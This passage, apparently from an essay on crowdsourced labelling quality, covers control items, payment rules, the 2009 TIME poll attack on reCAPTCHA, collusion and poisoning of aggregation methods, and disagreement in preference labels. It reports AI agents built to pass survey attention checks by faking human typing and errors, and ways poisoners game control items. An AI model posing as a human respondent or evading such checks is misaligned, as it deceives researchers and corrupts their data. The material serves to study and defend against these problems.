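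Some of the gain may also have come from which workers stayed. Many workers in the feedback conditions left after a few images, and the researchers think some left because of the checks. Their leaving still improves the labels, but by screening out workers rather than teaching them. Workers also had limited room to improve, because everyone in the experiment had already qualified for this kind of work.

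The timing of feedback also mattered. Workers who received it all at the start got worse as they went on, while those who received it throughout stayed at about the same level. An entry quiz would have the same weakness, since it cannot detect people whose attention fades later.

### Paying for correct control answers

Workers who earn a fixed amount per answer have a reason to guess when they are unsure. *Double or Nothing* (Shah and Zhou, 2014) proposes a payment rule that makes it more profitable to admit uncertainty. In the paper's example, a batch of questions includes three hidden control items, and every question has an "I'm not sure" button. The reward starts at 10 cents and doubles for each control item the worker gets right, up to 80 cents. Skipping a control item leaves the reward unchanged, and getting one wrong reduces it to zero.

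If the worker thinks an answer has probability p of being right, answering multiplies the expected reward by 2p and skipping leaves it unchanged, so answering is worthwhile only if p is above one half. To set a different threshold T, a correct answer must multiply the reward by 1/T. On a two-option question, the better guess is always at least 50% likely to be right, so workers will skip only if T is above one half.

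With T at 75%, three control items and the same maximum of 80 cents, the rule pays guessers much less than one that simply adds up a fee for each item:

| Worker's behaviour | Expected pay, multiplying | Expected pay, adding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses every two-option question | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Skips every question | 34 cents | 60 cents |
| Gets every control item right | 80 cents | 80 cents |

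Shah and Zhou proved that their rule is the only one that meets two requirements. Workers must earn the most by answering the questions where their confidence is above T and skipping the rest, and anyone whose attempted control answers are all wrong must receive the minimum payment, which here is zero.

The harshness of the rule follows from these requirements. A worker whose confidence is exactly T must expect the same pay from answering as from skipping. A worker who gets one control item wrong and skips the others earns nothing, so if they instead answer a second item with confidence T, their expected pay must also be zero. Because payments cannot be negative, they must earn nothing even if the second answer is right. Shah and Zhou repeat this step to show that one wrong answer must cancel any number of right ones.

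This is hard on careful people. Someone who answers every question and is right 90% of the time would lose the whole reward in 27% of batches with three control items and in 65% of batches with ten. Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers complete tens or hundreds of small tasks a day, so their earnings soon average out. Earnings would average out much more slowly for a lawyer who spends a week on one well-paid job.

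Shah and Zhou tested the idea in nine Mechanical Turk tasks, including image labelling and speech transcription, with 35 workers for each version of each task. Workers who could skip made far fewer mistakes on the questions they attempted. When the researchers took majority votes in the five multiple-choice tasks, the skipping version usually produced fewer wrong labels, often half as many or fewer, for about the same money. But the comparison group had neither the new pay rule nor a skip button, so the button alone may explain part of the difference. The researchers call the experiments preliminary because workers who meet a rule only a few times have little chance to learn how to exploit it.

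The rule also offers a way to avoid the problem Snapshot Serengeti had when testers overused "I don't know", because these workers give up a possible increase in pay when they choose that answer. The Snapshot Serengeti volunteers lost nothing by choosing it.

### Paying for agreement, or checking a few answers

Peer prediction is an attempt to reward honest work without known answers. It compares each worker's answers with other workers' and sets the payments so that a worker earns the most by answering honestly, provided the others do too. Paying workers only for agreement doesn't ensure honesty, since they can all give the same answer every time. More careful versions subtract the agreement expected by chance.

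Suppose two workers label photographs as "cat" or "dog", with equal numbers of each, and a careful worker is right 90% of the time. Two careful workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases. Their answers to *different* photographs match half the time, and the system subtracts this chance agreement, so each earns 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32 per photograph. Two workers who always type "cat" agree every time, whether on the same photograph or different ones, so they earn nothing.

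| What both workers do | Pay for agreement | Pay for agreement above chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Look carefully | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Always type "cat" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Guess at random | 0.50 | 0 |
| Type "cat" if the background is indoors, otherwise "dog" | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The last row shows the weakness. If half of the photographs were taken indoors, the two workers always agree and give each answer half the time. They earn more than careful workers for less effort, even if the background is unrelated to the animal.

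Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) that this weakness is general. Their motivating example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length and formatting at a glance. A payment rule that uses only the workers' reports, and requires no advance knowledge of their distribution, cannot identify which feature the workers are agreeing about, so it cannot guarantee that honest work will always be the most rewarding arrangement for everyone. According to Gao and colleagues, participants answered honestly in some experiments with agreement payments and colluded on uninformative answers in another.

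Their alternative is to have a trusted person check a few answers, reward workers for matching that person, and pay a flat amount for everything else. In the cat-and-dog example, let the checker always be right, and let the reward again be agreement minus chance agreement. A careful worker then earns 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 on each checked photograph, and a worker who goes by the background earns nothing. If looking carefully costs the worker effort worth 0.04 per photograph, care pays as soon as the share of checked photographs, p, satisfies

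0.40p > 0.04,

which means checking just over 10% of them.

Paying for agreement on the unchecked photographs increases the number of checks needed, because the checks have to outweigh the reward for coordinating. Careful workers now earn 0.40p + 0.32(1 − p) − 0.04 per photograph, while workers who coordinate on the background earn 0.50(1 − p). Careful work therefore earns more only when p exceeds about 38%. With flat pay, a worker's best choice does not depend on what anyone else does.

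Gao and colleagues prove the same ordering for every agreement scheme of this type that they knew of. They had also used checks with flat rewards in a large university class over three years, and report that the system worked well. Their analysis ignores the cost of the rewards, which is reasonable for grades but less so for wages. A project that checks one photograph in a hundred would have to offer ten times the reward in the example. But it can choose which answers to check after workers have submitted them, so there are no control items for workers to recognise.

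Checks work less well when a shortcut often gives the right answer. If workers could be right 80% of the time by guessing from the background, looking carefully would add only 0.10 to the reward for each checked photograph, and the project would have to check 40% of all photographs. If a shortcut were right more often than a careful worker, no amount of checking would give workers a reason to look carefully. AI models are now such a shortcut for many labelling tasks.

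### Workers who use AI models

In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated from typing records and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers had used a language model to complete a summarising task. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) cites this estimate but notes that summarising is not typical of survey work. Veselovsky's group also tried blocking copy and paste and showing the text as an image. Both measures reduced the use of language models but did not end it.

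*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that completes surveys without a person copying answers from a chatbot. It ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with a general prompt of about 500 words, and for each survey it received an age, education, income and home state. It kept a record of its earlier answers, typed one key at a time and made plausible typing errors. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are control items that test whether someone has read the question.

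Even if every human passed those checks, a pass would be only 1/0.998, or about 1.002, times as likely from a person as from this agent. Passing the control word was 95,000 times as likely from a person as from a guessing program. An imperfect score doesn't prove that a respondent is human either, because Westwood found that the agent adjusted its mistakes to its invented biography. It named 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree, and 30% when posing as someone who had not finished high school.

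An agent that can pass may not be widely used, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that warnings like Westwood's overstate the case and conflate separate risks. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Three sets of measurements published in 2026 differ widely, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs that a participant had used AI for at least one written answer. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents. They started with 12 tests and kept five that agents often failed and people rarely failed. Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use directly by matching the times of workers' submissions with chat histories donated by 408 Prolific workers who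 used ChatGPT every week.

| Researchers | What they counted | Prolific | Mechanical Turk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and Malkin | People with at least one suspected AI-written answer | Under 10% | Over 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five tests | 6% | 41% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions completed with ChatGPT's help | 1% | Not studied |

The contrast between the platforms is clearer than any single figure. Among 211 people who took Zhang and colleagues' survey in person, 2.4% failed a test, not significantly different from Prolific's 6%. The other five platforms had failure rates of 8.6% to 19.6%. Some online failures probably came from people who pasted text or looked things up, so 41% is not the share of agents. Sehgal and colleagues report that *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, also from 2026,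 put agents at no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. Two of that paper's authors are Prolific employees, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Of the workers who donated their histories, about 68% had used ChatGPT on a study at some point, but 5% of them accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers were more likely to use it on better-paid studies, even after accounting for study length, so higher pay may not solve the problem. The researchers running the studies paid for 99.6% of assisted submissions. These included all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and a chat showing that the study prohibited AI.

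The 1% figure could be too low, because the researchers did not see chats with other AI services, which three-quarters of the donors used more than once a month. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample regularly used ChatGPT. Sehgal and colleagues found no increase between December 2022 and February 2026.

### Countermeasures

The tests that still work look for differences in how people and programs answer, rather than checking whether the contributor can answer correctly. The most effective test in Zhang and colleagues' survey recorded typing and flagged unnaturally fast or evenly timed keystrokes and suspicious pasting. It caught every autonomous agent except one whose designer had studied the tests, and it flagged none of the people who came in person. The second most effective was a question that is easy for an AI model but hard for people, so a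 correct answer indicates an agent. Two more tests hid instructions in transparent text, which a program reads but a person does not see.

The fifth test was the behaviour score from reCAPTCHA version 3. It flagged another 3% of respondents on Mechanical Turk who had passed the other four tests, and between 0% and about 1% elsewhere.

A video-based attention check can also separate people from AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) reports that Çelebi, Exley and colleagues found that 98% of Prolific respondents passed one, compared with 17% of AI agents. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 6, which is useful alongside other tests but weak alone. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) similarly concluded that removing fake respondents of all kinds generally improves a poll, but that no single method removes them reliably.

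All of these tests depend on secrecy to some extent. Six agents whose designers did not know Zhang and colleagues' tests failed every time. The designer of a seventh agent knew the tests and could practise on them. That agent passed all four tests it tried to beat, which did not include reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 fee. The fraud is therefore unprofitable for now, but that protection will end if the cost of running such an agent falls below what the survey pays. Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing their tests.

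People who consult a chatbot but do the rest themselves are harder to catch. When a person helped the commercial agent ChatGPT Atlas through the survey, the five tests failed to detect it a third of the time. Prolific's chief executive, Phelim Bradley, says the company's checks for non-human behaviour, launched in February 2026, cover every question and were 100% accurate in internal testing. But those checks are meant to detect agents, and Prolific's separate check for AI-written text covers only open-ended answers. Sehgal and colleagues found choices, ratings or other short fixed answers in 53% of assisted submissions.

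Asking people not to use AI may be enough on a good platform. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among the 50 Prolific participants they asked not to use it, though it was already rare there. On Mechanical Turk, they blocked copying and pasting instead, which reduced AI use but also lowered data quality, perhaps because some workers couldn't answer well without a chatbot.

Because a few people account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking signs of it for each worker across many studies. Without the 21 heaviest users, the share of assisted submissions in their data would have fallen from 1% to 0.4%. Tracking correct answers to control items would not have identified these workers, and might have made them look reliable.

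### What a correct control answer still shows

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared AI models and crowd workers with the human coders of 14 published studies. On both easy and hard tasks, the models agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another, while the crowd workers agreed with the coders less. So if experts write the answers to a project's control items, a worker who has a model answer everything may outscore one who reads the texts.

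Suppose an honest worker gets 80% of control items right and a model gets 95%. On ten items, the worker has an 11% chance of a perfect score and the model has a 60% chance. A perfect score therefore makes the odds that the answers came from the model more than five times higher. A system that weights people by accuracy would give the most influence to those who used the model.

AI-written answers do no harm for some purposes. A library that wants to know whether a smudged word is "modern" or "modem" needs the right reading, and a correct answer to a similar control item is evidence that it will get one, whether a person or a model did the reading. But the library has to be careful when counting votes. Three workers who consult the same model will repeat its mistakes, so their agreement may be little better evidence than one answer.

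Other projects need the judgement itself to be human. Of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found, 55% included help with a subjective answer, such as an attitude, a preference or an evaluation. A developer who asks which of two explanations people find clearer learns nothing about people from a model's choice, even a sensible one. In reCAPTCHA's early years, a correct control word was good evidence of a human reader because programs could not read the word. When a model can answer the control items, passing them is evidence that the answers are correct, but not that a person made the judgement. Typing records can provide some evidence of that, but they cannot detect someone who copies an answer by hand from a second screen.

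## Deliberate attackers and coordinated groups

Workers who copy answers from a chatbot want to save time and don't care what the label is, but some contributors want the system to record a particular wrong answer and may recruit others to help. One such group submitted answers to reCAPTCHA in April 2009.

### The TIME poll

Users of the message board 4chan, acting under the name Anonymous, wanted the board's founder, known as moot, to win TIME magazine's yearly online poll on the world's most influential people. They also wanted the initials of the top 21 candidates to spell an in-joke, "marblecake, also the game". The Music Machinery blog post *Inside the precision hack* describes the automatic voting programs they wrote, one of which cast ten million votes in two weeks. About a dozen people did most of the work, and a thousand or more others ran the programs.

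About two weeks before the poll ended, TIME added reCAPTCHA to it, and the programs stopped working at once. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* describes what the group did next. Members first tried to read the words with OCR software, but gave up after a few days. They then planned to type the control word correctly and always enter the same crude word for the unknown one. They reasoned that if they did this often enough, reCAPTCHA would store the crude word as the answer for many images, and a program that always typed it could vote again.

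With the deadline close, they didn't wait to see whether this would work, and voted by hand. A rule sheet explained how to recognise the control word by its appearance and the type of word it was. Members usually typed only that word, which doubled their speed. A motivated voter could enter 30 votes a minute, and some kept going for more than 40 hours. reCAPTCHA had reduced the attack from tens of millions of votes to about 200,000 entered by hand, but these were enough to keep the group's message intact when TIME published the results on 27 April.

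Von Ahn replied that the plan to flood the unknown words with false answers could never have worked. reCAPTCHA served more than 400 million challenges a week, showed each unknown word to several users chosen at random, and recorded only answers from people who got the control word right. He said the attackers would have needed at least 100 times as many false answers to have any effect, and would still have faced other defences.

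Ben Maurer, the service's chief engineer, mentioned filters for people who kept typing offensive words. A reader objected that an inoffensive word like "cabbage" would have worked just as well. Maurer answered that there were other filters, which he did not describe, and that even without this one, getting a false result was "essentially impossible". He also thought people gained little by typing only one word, because most of them, especially paid typists, were not very good at picking the right one. The group's results suggest that determined volunteers with a rule sheet did better.

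Scott C, an ESPN developer preparing a similar poll, started the forum thread *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA* (2009). In it, the reCAPTCHA team advised removing suspicious votes quickly, so that attackers never see their candidate on top, but not immediately, because attackers could then work out which votes the filters had caught. The face-labelling experiment found that honest workers do better with immediate feedback. Such feedback also helps attackers adjust.

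### One chance in 10¹⁵

The *Science* paper had already considered poisoning in 2008 and called it "infeasible". Control words got their answers from visitors, so an attacker might try to create false ones. To do that, the first three people to see an unknown word would all have to give the same false answer and also pass their own control words. Someone who guesses at random among 100,000 control words passes three times in a row with probability

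(1/100,000)³ = 1/10¹⁵.

The arithmetic is correct for an attacker who cannot read, but the TIME voters could. A person who reads control words with 95% accuracy passes three in a row about 86% of the time, whatever they type for the unknown word. The control word was therefore almost no defence against them. Their main obstacle was that they could not choose which unknown words they saw.

A simple model shows how much this mattered. Let f be the attackers' share of the recorded answers. The attackers all type the same false word, and honest visitors always read correctly. Under reCAPTCHA's voting rule, the false word then needs three visitors, and the correct word only two if one OCR program has read it correctly. The attackers win if the first three answers are theirs, or if one of the first three is honest and the fourth is theirs. The probability is

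f³ + 3f³(1 − f) = f³(1 + 3(1 − f)).

If both programs misread the word, honest visitors need three votes as well, and the attackers' chance rises by 6f³(1 − f)².

| Attackers' share of answers | Chance of a false label if one program was right | If both programs were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05% | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 800 million |
| 10% | 0.37% | 0.86% |
| 30% | 8.4% | 16% |

The first row shows the TIME group's share if all 200,000 of its challenges had contained the crude word and come in a single week. This overstates the share, since members had often typed only one word. At 2.7 challenges per word, visitors were deciphering about 150 million words a week, so the expected number of false labels was about 0.1, and the group probably did not change a word in any book.

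With 100 times as many false answers, the attackers' share would have been about 5%, and they would have corrupted roughly 100,000 words a week. Von Ahn's estimate of how large an attack would have to be to have any effect therefore looks about right. Even then, the group probably would not have got its voting programs working again. reCAPTCHA served every control word equally often, so if it applied that rule to the stored answers, the crude word would have come up once in 100,000 challenges, no matter how many images had it as their stored answer.

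An attacker who only wanted to damage the books could have succeeded more often by typing a plausible mistake. If one program had misread "modern" as "modem", attackers who also typed "modem" would have needed only two votes. At a 10% share, they would have succeeded 2.8% of the time instead of 0.37%.

When attackers supply a small share f of the answers, doubling f makes a false label almost eight times as likely, so reCAPTCHA's best protection was its size. Attackers would have had to solve about 170 million challenges a week to supply 30% of its answers. In a labelling job with 100 honest workers, a group would need only 43 accounts to reach the same share, if all the accounts were equally active.

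### Ability and honesty

A correct control word is evidence that someone can read, but it is weak evidence of their intentions. The TIME voters could read well but deliberately gave false answers. Another group of skilled readers probably gave mostly honest answers, even though they worked for people with bad intentions.

Some attackers worked for CAPTCHA-solving services, which spammers paid to get past website checks. For *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues bought answers from eight such services and signed up as workers at two of the sites that supplied those services. Prices started at $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs. Some workers earned only $0.50 per thousand, or 18 cents an hour at ten seconds per CAPTCHA. At all but one of the services, 86% to 89% of the answers were correct, and an answer typically arrived within 14 seconds. On one of the two worker sites, reCAPTCHA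 accounted for 38% of the jobs.

That site had its own control items. New workers first had to solve about 30 CAPTCHAs whose answers the site already knew, and those who stayed accurate got more work when jobs were scarce. Paid typists were poor at telling which reCAPTCHA word was the control, so the surest way to keep their jobs was to read both correctly, which means spammers were probably paying for accurate transcriptions of old books.

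Hiring these workers to poison reCAPTCHA would have been cheap but not very effective. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that the whole industry could solve roughly a million CAPTCHAs a day. A week of that capacity would have cost about $7,000 and supplied about 1.7% of reCAPTCHA's answers. Even if every worker had lied as instructed, by the formula above the buyer would have falsified about one in 50,000 of the words that one OCR program had read correctly.

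Control items can expose dishonest people indirectly, because someone who lies about everything will fail them unless they can tell which items are controls. But someone who lies only about certain items may pass even when the controls are perfectly hidden. Imagine a contributor who labels product reviews honestly except for those of one brand, which make up 1% of the total. If the project tests this person with 50 reviews drawn at random, there is a 61% chance that none concerns the brand. If one does, the false label will probably look like a slip by someone who is 98% accurate. To catch this person, the project would need many control items about that brand, and would have to know beforehand that someone had a reason to lie about it.

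### Why small pools of control items leak

A group whose members compare notes can also identify control items that look exactly like the rest. Experts' time is expensive, so projects usually write a small set of control items and show them to every worker, but show each ordinary item to only a few. An item that many members of the group have seen is therefore probably a control.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters is Gold*, modelled this for a job with 2,000 ordinary items, each needing three answers, and 100 control items. As on CrowdFlower, workers take a quiz of ten control items and then see pages with nine ordinary items and one control. Once 50 workers have completed the quiz and one page, each control item has appeared 5.5 times on average, and each ordinary item only about 0.2 times. In the model, this gap is large enough that workers who pool what they have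 seen recognise a control item more than 99.9% of the time.

More control items make this harder. When there were 16% as many control items as ordinary items and each worker answered 30 questions, the chance of recognising a control item was below 20% after a quarter of the work.

The researchers then simulated the attack using records from two real jobs, in which workers had classified sentences by their political content. The simulated workers answered an item carefully only if it was probably a control, and guessed otherwise. In the larger job, with 76,183 answers from 230 workers, they saved about half their time. Their average score on the control items fell by about 4% and stayed above the 70% needed to keep working. In versions of the smaller job with fewer control items or fewer answers per item, the simulated workers needed a fifth of the original time.

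These results assume that every worker takes part. If only half do, by the end of the job they know about as much as the full group would have known halfway through. But even a few successful cheats can do damage if the project weights people by their scores. On a two-option task, a cheat who gets 85% of the controls right gets a log-odds weight of 1.73, although their guesses on the other items should have a weight of zero.

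Workers who can cheat do not always do so. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020) describes a later experiment in which Checco and colleagues showed workers which items were likely to be controls. The workers spent more time on those items but did not neglect the others, and the overall quality of their work improved. A group organised to save time or plant wrong labels might well behave differently.

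The most direct remedy is a larger pool of control items, but it is expensive. Checco and colleagues estimate that raising the share of control items from 4.4% to 12.4% in the smaller job would have added 54% to the cost of the crowd work. Collecting more answers for each ordinary item made little difference. Keeping the same workers for longer is cheaper, because fewer newcomers have to take the entry quiz and each person sees a control item only once. If a program can generate items together with their answers, a project can also create new control items for every worker.

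Suppose 100 workers each answer 60 ordinary items and 17 controls. They supply 6,000 ordinary answers, or three for each of 2,000 items. If the pool has 100 control items, each control appears 17 times. For each control to appear only three times, like the ordinary items, the pool would need about 570 controls, more than a quarter of the number of ordinary items.

reCAPTCHA had more than 100,000 control words. If the TIME group had pooled all 200,000 of its challenges, it would have seen each control word only about twice. The pool also renewed itself from visitors' agreed readings, so nobody had to pay an expert to write the answers.

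The drawback was that reCAPTCHA took its answers from the same public it was testing. Contributors cannot change the answers in an expert-written set, though they can learn to recognise its few items. reCAPTCHA's 100,000 control words were too many to learn easily through repetition, but anyone who got three matching false answers accepted could add a control word with a false answer. The large pool also did not hide the visual differences between the two words, and the TIME voters needed only those differences to tell the words apart.

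### Groups that earn influence

Methods that estimate reliability from agreement, such as Dawid and Skene's, need no control items, but a group can exploit them too. Its members can gain influence by agreeing with the consensus on items they don't care about, then use that influence on the items they do care about.

Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, tested attacks on data from 38 workers who had rated the sentiment of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. One of the aggregation methods they studied gives each worker the weight

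w = ln(all workers' total squared distance from the consensus / this worker's squared distance).

If all 38 workers are equally far from the consensus, each has a weight of ln 38, or about 3.6. A worker whose squared distance from the consensus is a hundredth of the average has a weight of about 8.2. The consensus is itself a weighted average, so when a group of workers pulls the consensus towards their own answers, their weights rise and everyone else's fall. With 10% of workers malicious, the attack raised the average error to 93.69 points, nearly half the scale.

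In the most powerful version of this attack, the attackers know the method and every honest answer. In *RDPP-TD* (2025), a study of data collected through people's mobile devices, the same aggregation method performed well when 20% of contributors colluded and much worse when 40% did. The share of colluding contributors that a method can withstand probably depends on how much they know and how carefully they choose their answers.

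One defence that Fang and colleagues propose divides the workers on each item into small groups, takes a weighted average of the answers in each group, and uses the median of those averages. A few extreme answers can then distort only the groups they fall into. Another defence removes workers whose answers have an unusually large effect on the result. Both reduced the errors substantially.

Identifying the members of a group is harder. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) simulated scientific reviewers who secretly agreed to bid to review one another's papers. Colluders made up 5% of reviewers, and each detection method was set to flag 5% of the honest ones. The best F1 score was 0.322, where 1 means flagging every colluder and nobody else. In a pool of 1,000 reviewers, that means flagging about 19 of the 50 colluders and about 48 honest people.

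### When most contributors are unreliable

Voting fails if most contributors are dishonest and give the same false answers. Other methods can still recover the truth, but they need more than the contributors' answers. Suppose 40% of contributors answer a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, another 40% always give the opposite answer, and the rest guess. The answers reveal two equally large groups that contradict each other on every question, but not which group is honest. A trusted person can identify the honest group by answering a single question.

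Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, turn this idea into a general guarantee. Raters score items for quality from 0 to 1, and at least a fraction α of the raters are reliable. A manager wants to find the best fraction β of the items. Reliable raters broadly agree about which items are better, so they should form one large group. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, or five if α is 20%. The manager rates a few items chosen at random and relies on the raters who match those ratings best.

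In practice, two raters will seldom have rated the same items, so their ratings cannot be compared directly. The method instead treats all the ratings as one large table with most of the entries missing, and looks for a small number of patterns that could explain the rest. To get a selection whose average quality is within ε of the best possible, the numbers of ratings needed are, apart from constant factors,

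each rater: 1/(βα³ε⁴)

the manager: ln(1/(αβε)) / (βε²).

When there are as many raters as items, the number of items that the manager and each rater need to rate does not depend on how many raters and items there are. If 40% of raters are reliable and the manager wants to find the better half of the items to within 0.1, the manager needs to rate about 780 items. Each rater would have to rate more than 300,000, which is far too many for a real project. Steinhardt and colleagues believe the number per rater can be reduced, and suggest a formula that would bring it down to about 230, but they have not proved it.

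The guarantee allows the unreliable raters to collude and to know exactly how the reliable ones behave. It makes stronger demands on everyone else:

- Reliable raters must make their mistakes independently.
- The project must decide at random who rates what.
- When the manager considers one item clearly better than another, reliable raters must on average think so too.

The manager rates items last, so again a group has no control items to discover. reCAPTCHA met the second condition, and random assignment defeated the flood. The first condition is harder to meet because honest people may misread a word the same way or consult the same AI model.

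The number of answers that a project can link to each contributor also matters. For questions with two possible answers, Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, prove that a few trusted answers are enough to recover almost all of the rest if

α > 1/(2 − 2p)ʳ,

where p is the error rate of reliable contributors and r is the number of items each person answers.

| Items per contributor | Reliable share needed if they make no mistakes | If they make 10% mistakes |
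| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Over 50% | Over 56% |
| 2 | Over 25% | Over 31% |
| 4 | Over 6.3% | Over 9.5% |
| 10 | Over 0.1% | Over 0.28% |

At or below these limits, the unreliable contributors can make the combined answers look like coin tosses and contain no information. reCAPTCHA did not link a visitor's answers across challenges, which is the case in the first row, so it needed an honest majority.

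The lower rows require roughly as many contributors as the number of items raised to the power r. For 1,000 items, that means about a million people if each answers two, and 10³⁰ if each answers ten. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) describes a less demanding method for training a classifier. Even when 80% of workers are hostile, it needs only a fixed number of trusted checks and a constant multiple of the labels that would be needed from perfectly reliable workers.

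In all of these methods, the trusted answers determine which group's answers count. Meister and Valiant suggest using this deliberately. For example, a company whose large product survey did not record who was a student could hire a few students to rate some of the products, then use their ratings to recover students' opinions of the rest. Matching the checker shows that a group is accurate when the questions are factual and the checker is right, but on matters of taste it shows only that the group shares the checker's taste.

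## Preference judgements: known items without a single right answer

Many of the questions AI developers ask people are partly a matter of taste. A choice between two AI responses may have no right answer, unlike a smudged word, which was either "modern" or "modem". This difference changes what votes and control items can show.

### What a vote threshold does to a split

The usual formula for turning two reward-model scores into a predicted choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It depends only on the difference between the scores. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, that difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The model cannot distinguish a public in which everyone picks A six times in ten from one in which 60% always pick A and 40% always pick B, because the difference is the same in both cases.

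Suppose a project settles this pair the way reCAPTCHA settled a word that both OCR programs had misread, by waiting for three matching answers. B wins if it gets its third vote first, which can happen after three, four or five answers. The probability is

0.4³ × (1 + 3 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.6²) ≈ 0.32.

The label therefore goes to the minority's choice about a third of the time. Asking for more votes makes this less likely:

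| Share of people who prefer A | Chance that B wins, first to three votes | Chance that B wins, first to ten votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 32% | 19% |
| 70% | 16% | 3% |
| 80% | 6% | 0.2% |

When 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, collecting more votes doesn't preserve the minority's preference, because the label records only the winner. It also exaggerates the majority's lead across many such pairs. With one vote per pair, the majority's choice wins 60% of the labels. It wins 68% under the first-to-three rule and 81% under first-to-ten. A reward model trained on these multi-vote labels learns a stronger preference than people have.

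Reaching the threshold is also no longer evidence that anybody read the responses. Five people who flip coins between two options always produce at least three matching answers, whereas five people typing random words from a list of 100,000 would do so about once in a billion attempts. Even three matching answers in a row are weak evidence, because coin-flippers produce them 25% of the time and careful readers produce them 28% of the time on a pair that splits readers 60/40.

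### How often people agree

Splits like this are common. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 graduate students compared two chatbot responses and could choose either one or "no preference". *TaP* (2025) used a similar comparison and allowed ties. In *Play Favorites* (2025), an in-house team trained on detailed guidelines scored responses one at a time.

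| Data | Measure | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Two people choose the same argument | 56% |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Two people give the same answer | 59% |
| *TaP* | Agreement among people | Nearly 80% |
| *Play Favorites* | All three people give the same score | 81% |

The 56% comes from people who passed both of the study's attention checks. Two people would agree that often if every pair of arguments split the public about 67 to 33.

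People do not always agree with themselves either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% when they had first called one response "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". Someone who picked their usual favourite in each pair 80% of the time would repeat 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of their choices. The average participant would fail a project's control items if those items used the participant's own earlier answers and the pass mark were 70%.

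Some published datasets report much higher agreement. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and the weighted version penalises large differences more than small ones. Three to five people judged each pair on a six-point scale. The team kept the three answers that agreed most, then dropped any pair on which even those three were far apart. This selection would raise measured agreement even among random answers, just as any five coin flips include at least three that match. Wang and colleagues list it among the reasons for the high figure, along with strict recruitment and quality control. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the series, quality checks raised kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706,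 and the teams excluded about half of all annotations.

Noise in individual choices matters less when a developer only wants an overall result. *LLMAdBench* (2026) measured how people like advertisements to appear in chatbot responses. When the researchers split the judgements randomly into two halves, the overall preferences in each half closely matched, with a reliability of about 0.97. An average over thousands of judgements can be this consistent even if the label on any one pair is unreliable.

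### Why they disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that had kept each person's answer. People preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, not counting pairs where everyone's preference was slight. In a sample of these pairs, more than 75% of the disagreements involved differences in taste or an unclear request, which suggests that better workers would not remove most of them.

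Response length was the most common cause of disagreement. One user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and people had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", which could be a request for either a chatty impersonation of a database or a command prompt. Errors in the responses contributed to 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. These percentages are approximate, because a disagreement can have several causes and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the disagreements (a kappa of just under 0.6).

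*Skywork-Reward-V2* gives a second reason to think that much of the disagreement is real. When the people relabelling its comparisons had language models to check facts for them, their agreement with the original labels rose from 81% to 87% in objective cases, but only from 76% to 77% in subjective ones.

Preference labels also depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students rate each response separately and compare the responses in pairs. The preferences implied by a student's ratings matched that student's direct choices only 60% of the time. Few pairs caused strong disagreement in both formats, so a pair's ambiguity depended partly on the format.

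### Golden questions

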